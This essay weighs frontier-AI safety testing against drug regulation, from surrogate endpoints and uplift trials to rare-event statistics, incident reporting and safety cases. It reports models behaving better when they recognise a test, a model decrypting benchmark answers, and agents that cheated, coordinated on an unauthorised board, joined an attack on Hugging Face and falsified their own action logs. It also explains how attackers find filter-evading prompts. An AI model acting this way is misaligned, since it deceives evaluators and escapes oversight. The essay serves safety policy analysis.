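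Earlier policies tied retesting more closely to training. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Neither trigger would have led to a new test after Sol's jump from 13% to 95%, because Zeng and colleagues did no further training. At least one trigger should therefore depend on what outsiders achieve. For example, a policy could require a developer to retest a model whenever anyone raises its score on a public hacking test by ten points.

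Safety margins allow for progress between tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) set alert thresholds that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous, leaving time for the next round of tests. The company could lower the thresholds if models improved faster than the margin allowed. It has since revised the framework twice.

Suppose Heron becomes dangerous at a score of 70%, the developer tests it every four months, and scores rise by five points a month. The alert should then go off at 50%. The forecast of five points a month is the least reliable part of this calculation. On ARC-AGI-3, the best verified score on the standard setup rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. Extending those figures to November gives about 15% on a straight line and more than 100% on an exponential curve, but Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

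Anthropic also couldn't predict with confidence how large a buffer it needed between the models it tested and the danger level. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped that number in 2024 for this reason.

OpenAI has sometimes avoided forecasting by treating a model as over a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI is right to err on the side of caution. But as models reach top scores on more tests, developers will be able to rule out less, and a threshold that every new model is assumed to cross doesn't help anyone decide which models need the most protection.

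### When renewal becomes a formality

Critics of renewal worry that a developer will change the date on last quarter's report and sign it again. Anthropic's experience partly supports this concern. Its first policy required tests every three months, and it later found that this led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation. Some tests also lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought this posed little risk, but it extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. Making evaluations expire sooner can therefore produce more recent but weaker evidence.

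The same people often write the original conclusion and judge whether it still holds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a Risk Report both covers models that have crossed its threshold for automated research and omits from its public version information important to judging the risk. It can also choose to get one, and its board of independent trustees can demand one.

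Each renewal can also make the next one easier to justify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in part that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. That experience is reasonable evidence, but it accumulates with every report that finds no problems, regardless of how hard anyone looked for them.

In 2023, the European Commission proposed giving most medicines an unlimited authorization from the start, partly to cut paperwork. European regulators already monitor side effects continuously, so the five-year renewal adds less than it appears to. A regulator that could monitor frontier models as closely might also need fewer fixed renewal dates.

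One way to help keep evaluations current is to run cheap tests often and expensive ones less often. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's plan to do this in its 2025 framework, with automated "Scalable Evaluations" and rarer, more rigorous "Deep Dives." *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has been rewriting that framework since the summer.

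Each renewal of a negative finding should also include at least one method that nobody tried in the previous round. Otherwise, the developer only confirms that the old methods still fail.

A regulator could also check the testers by occasionally having the developer train a hidden ability into a copy of the model and give that copy to the testing team without telling them. For example, the copy might be able to break into a certain kind of network when given the right tools. A team that repeats last quarter's routine will probably miss this. If it does, the regulator could shorten the expiry dates on the team's other negative findings until the team has redone those tests.

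## Evidence of harm without clinical outcomes

A heart failure drug trial can count deaths, but even a recent, well-run AI evaluation counts things like correct answers and break-ins on a test network. Someone then has to infer from those counts how many people might get hurt. Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem when they approve a drug on indirect evidence, and they have sometimes made serious mistakes.

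### Surrogate endpoints and the heart trial

A clinical endpoint, such as death, stroke or days in the hospital, measures how patients feel, function or survive. A surrogate endpoint stands in for a clinical one. Blood pressure is a good surrogate for strokes, because many trials of different drugs have found that lowering it prevents them. Sponsors like surrogates because they are quick. A drug can lower blood pressure within weeks, but proving that it prevents strokes takes years and thousands of patients.

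For serious diseases, FDA will sometimes accept a surrogate with a weaker record. Under 21 CFR 314.510, the rule on accelerated approval, FDA can approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The sponsor must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and FDA can withdraw the drug if those trials fail. FDA approved eteplirsen this way, with dystrophin as the surrogate.

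Confirming a drug's benefit can take years. FDA approved Makena in 2011 because it seemed to reduce births before 37 weeks. The confirmatory trial's results came out in 2019 and showed no benefit, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023. Congress now lets FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

The most famous failure of a surrogate involved heart rhythm. After a heart attack, many people get extra beats from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and doctors in the 1980s knew that patients with many extra beats were more likely to die. A causal link was plausible because extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, and a fibrillating heart stops pumping blood. Flecainide and similar drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save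 lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this, starting in 1987. It enrolled patients with at least six extra beats an hour who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. Doctors first gave them the drugs and randomized only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone in the main comparison.

According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients then got flecainide or a related drug, encainide, and 743 got a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs and 26 on placebo had died, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and the risk of death from an irregular heartbeat by 3.6.

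The investigators stopped giving both drugs in 1989. They kept testing a third drug, ethmozine, but stopped that trial in 1992 because more patients were dying on the drug than on placebo (*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* describes the history).

A doctor in ordinary practice would have struggled to notice the extra deaths. People who have had a heart attack often die suddenly, so she would have blamed the heart disease. The extra deaths became clear only through comparison with a placebo group.

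Even an outcome trial provides direct evidence only about the kind of people who were in it. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence that it held for them.

### From a test score to someone getting hurt

An AI test score is a surrogate too, and it is several steps away from the outcome. For biological weapons and hacking, the steps look roughly like this:

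| Step | What a tester can measure | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers questions | Score on a written test | Plentiful |
| The model does the task | Success at reading laboratory data or breaking into a network | Good for hacking, thin for laboratory work |
| The model helps a person do the task | People's success with and without it | Several studies at a computer, one large one in a laboratory |
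| Someone gets hurt | Deaths, outbreaks, money lost | Forecasts for biology, some real incidents for hacking |

Even the written tests may not measure what their names suggest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, a math exam written for students without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle harder ones.

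About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. FDA's statisticians would be unlikely to accept a drug application without uncertainty estimates.

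These figures depend on the judgment of 29 reviewers, who agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds up to 2024, so it is better evidence about general practice in the field than about any particular test of dangerous ability.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks." Their relevance is only theorized because nobody has checked those tasks against actual harm.

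OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data rather than the clean images in published papers. These tasks are closer to laboratory work, but someone still has to do the experiment. Hacking, by contrast, requires no physical work, so a test on a realistic network can cover nearly the whole job.

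### Whether AI helps a novice in the laboratory

Uplift studies test the third step. On computer-based tasks, access to a model has a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a virology test, novices with AI averaged 28%, compared with 5% for those with only the internet.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) moved the comparison into a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

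For eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups worked four hours a day on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They practiced on a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

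| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close. The AI group reached that goal about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

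This is reassuring, but less so than the headline result suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. AI could therefore have helped quite a lot even though the study found no significant difference.

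The study also didn't test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into one project. The participants were novices, not trained biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against using the study as an estimate of the worst case.

One explanation for the AI group's failure is that its members lacked tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people get only by doing it and that a chatbot can't easily supply. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

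But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks for the DNA assembly task and found that the models had often given bad advice. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right DNA pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and used them. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore about 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

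Some of the 27 who used the wrong pieces might have failed in the lab anyway. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about a model released now. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Nobody has yet published a trial of similar size with current models, which would be the obvious way to settle this.

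Such trials are hard to fit around model releases. The study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to one of its authors (METR, 2026). He proposes running a trial about every six months and using quick benchmarks for the releases in between.

This resembles accelerated approval, since the developer would release a model based on a surrogate and a slower study would check the surrogate later. But as he acknowledges, this approach only makes sense if the developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, which rules out open-weight models.

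The studies that fit into a release schedule are much weaker. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the developer ran before launching Beam. Novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The result wasn't statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

Kimi K3 is a reasonable comparison if the question is what Beam adds to the help already available. But if every developer only has to show that its model is about as helpful as the last one, attackers can get a little more help from each release without any study showing cause for concern.

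The last step, from uplift to harm, rests on forecasts. Forecasters surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core laboratory tasks, which was far from the actual results.

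The trial corrected that forecast within months, but checking the outbreak forecast against experience will take much longer. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is 1% a year and AI doubles it to 2%. The chance of going ten years without one falls only from 90% to 82%, so we would learn almost nothing from ten such years about whether the forecasters were right.

### What no events in 3,000 trials can rule out

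Suppose a tester runs Heron, the invented model from earlier, 3,000 times and never sees it do anything dangerous. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the tester can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without an event | Highest rate not ruled out | Events that rate would allow in 10 million uses |
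|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

Trials of a new drug often include only a few thousand people, so the FDA approves it knowing that rarer side effects may turn up later. It can accept this because the benefits and risks mostly fall on the same patients. A drug that saves 200 of every 10,000 patients and kills one still does far more good than harm. A single failure of a frontier model, however, could hurt thousands of people who never used it.

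AI testers can afford more trials than drug developers can. Three million short prompts at one cent each cost $30,000, but three million long agent tasks at $10 each would cost $30 million, which is a lot for one test of one behavior. The trials also have to be independent. If a tester rewords the same 3,000 situations 1,000 times each, the resulting three million trials may provide little more evidence than the original 3,000.

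The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will face after release, but attackers don't choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past Heron's filter. A tester who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 0.3% chance of finding one that works. An attacker whose software tries a million has a 63% chance, and once he finds one, he can reuse it and post it online.

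An attacker can also choose when to attack. He might wait until the developer loosens a filter, somebody releases better agent software, or a holiday weekend leaves few people watching the logs. The tester measured the average failure rate across all users, which is almost unrelated to the attacker's chance of success.

Another problem is that a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. A heart patient can't protect his liver from a drug's side effects by knowing that he is in a trial. If Heron recognizes 90% of the 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 are informative, and the highest rate of bad behavior that the tester can't rule out rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

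Recent models recognize tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where a judge with access to readings of the model's internal states concluded that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The card, cheema argues, gives readers little idea of how that awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much.

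An outside test suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat, then added one line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The test covered a single situation and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

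The method is worth copying on a larger scale, but good behavior both with and without the extra line is ambiguous. The model may behave well everywhere, or it may have recognized the test without being told.

### Reports of harm after release

Drug companies keep collecting evidence once a drug is on sale. They have 15 days to tell the FDA about any side effect that is both serious and missing from the label, whether or not anyone has proved that the drug caused it. Doctors and patients can send reports too. The FDA's analysts look for unusual patterns in these reports. If 10% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 2% for other drugs, the analysts have a reason to investigate.

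This system is good at catching rare and strange reactions but poor at catching an increase in events that are already common. It would probably have missed most of the deaths from flecainide.

California's SB 53 also gives frontier developers 15 days to report, but it only requires them to report "critical safety incidents." They have 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. These deadlines are at least as strict as the one for drugs, but developers have far less to report.

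Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a developer loses control of a model, with the same result;
- a catastrophic risk, such as one of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, actually causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

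A drug company has to report even one patient's unexplained liver failure, but an AI developer doesn't have to tell California that a criminal used its model to break into one company. The state therefore won't get thousands of small reports in which an analyst could spot a pattern.

The law also lets the public send reports, but victims can't easily fill the gap. A patient with liver damage knows which pills she took, but a hospital that finds its files encrypted usually doesn't know whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model. The developer may have the evidence in its logs, but somebody has to know to look for it. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no logs.

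### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is one of the few incidents that outsiders have investigated in detail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the days around it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark that required each to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

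The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR found that some agents joined even though they had recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task.

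Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. This matters whenever reviewers rely on transcripts to evaluate a model.

For the investigation, three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted.

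The agents influenced one another, which is the biggest problem for rare-event statistics. One agent set up the main board, and hundreds of others found it and joined in, so the 700 attackers are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. A tester who had run 3,000 agents one at a time and seen no attacks would have had no basis for predicting what happened, because the agents' behavior depended on being able to find each other.

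It is unclear whether SB 53 would require a developer to report a similar break-in. Nobody died or was injured, so the developer would have to report it only if the falsified records counted as deceiving the company in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, which is open to dispute. Yet incidents like this one have already changed at least one developer's view of its own risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low," citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

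A legal duty to keep studying a product after release doesn't guarantee that the studies happen. Five years after the 2008 drug approvals that Carpenter and Ezell cite, sponsors had met fewer than a third of their study commitments. A sponsor with a drug on the market has little to gain from a study that might lead to its withdrawal. An AI developer would have the same incentive, and would probably have stopped selling the model within five years.

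### Safety cases

When nobody can run an outcome trial, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of a particular use is acceptable. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on one, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case starts with one main claim and breaks it into smaller ones that somebody can check. For Heron, the main claim might be that selling access to it won't raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than an agreed amount. The supporting claims might be:

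- Heron's filter blocks 90% of serious attempts to get dangerous help, according to outside attackers who tried to get past it.
- Staff who monitor accounts catch 80% of the people who get through, according to drills with undercover testers.
- Thieves are unlikely to be able to steal the weights, according to a security review.

If the filter and the monitoring fail independently, 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of serious attempts succeed. If the trick that beats the filter also makes a request look innocent to the monitoring staff, the figure could be as high as 10%. In a safety case, the developer has to state that it assumes independence, and a reviewer can demand evidence for that assumption, which a table of test scores would not prompt anyone to question.

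A developer also has to say which claims its safety case depends on. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. A safety case for the public version, Fable 5.1, would therefore have to depend on the safeguards rather than on the model being too weak to help.

The heart trial is a good reason to be wary of safety cases, because a safety case can only cover the dangers its writer has thought of. In 1986, a capable cardiologist could have written a persuasive one for giving flecainide to people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients with extra beats died more often, the beats could set off fatal fibrillation, and the drug suppressed them. Each claim had evidence behind it, but the trial showed that the conclusion was wrong, contrary to what most cardiologists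 expected.

People who write safety cases also tend to believe the conclusion before they start. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe, given its long record. A second team assigned to argue that the product is dangerous would help, provided it had the same access to the evidence.

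### Harms that somebody can count

Some harms from AI are common enough to measure directly, and measuring them would reduce the need for arguments like these. Insurers, police forces and security companies already count ransomware attacks and online fraud. A count of real victims includes harms that nobody predicted, and it isn't affected if a model behaves differently when tested.

Counting harms works best when the person using the model is the one who might be harmed. A developer can then run something very close to a drug trial by giving an update to a random half of its users and comparing outcomes in the two halves. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o had this design, but it measured a surrogate, whether people liked the new version, rather than whether they were better or worse off a month later. Existing methods could measure the real outcome, with users' consent and some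 care with their privacy.

The same design fails for cyberattacks. If a developer gives a hacking-capable model to half of its customers, the criminals among them can attack anybody, including people in the other half. Regulators can only compare total attacks over time. Suppose insurers record 10,000 attacks a month. Chance alone would move that number by about 100 either way, so an extra 500 after Heron's release would stand out. But a newly discovered flaw in popular software or another company's model released in the same month could also add 500.

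Harms can also be counted only after they occur. Society can tolerate that for fraud, where the developer can learn what to fix from a few thousand cases, but not for engineered pandemics.

But counts of the smaller harms can test part of the argument about the larger ones, if the developer commits to a prediction. Heron's safety case might include a prediction that investigators will trace no more than ten ransomware attacks a year to the model. If they have traced 40 by June, the filter or the monitoring is much weaker than the developer claimed. The developer would then also have to redo the biological part of the case, because that part relies on the same filter and staff.
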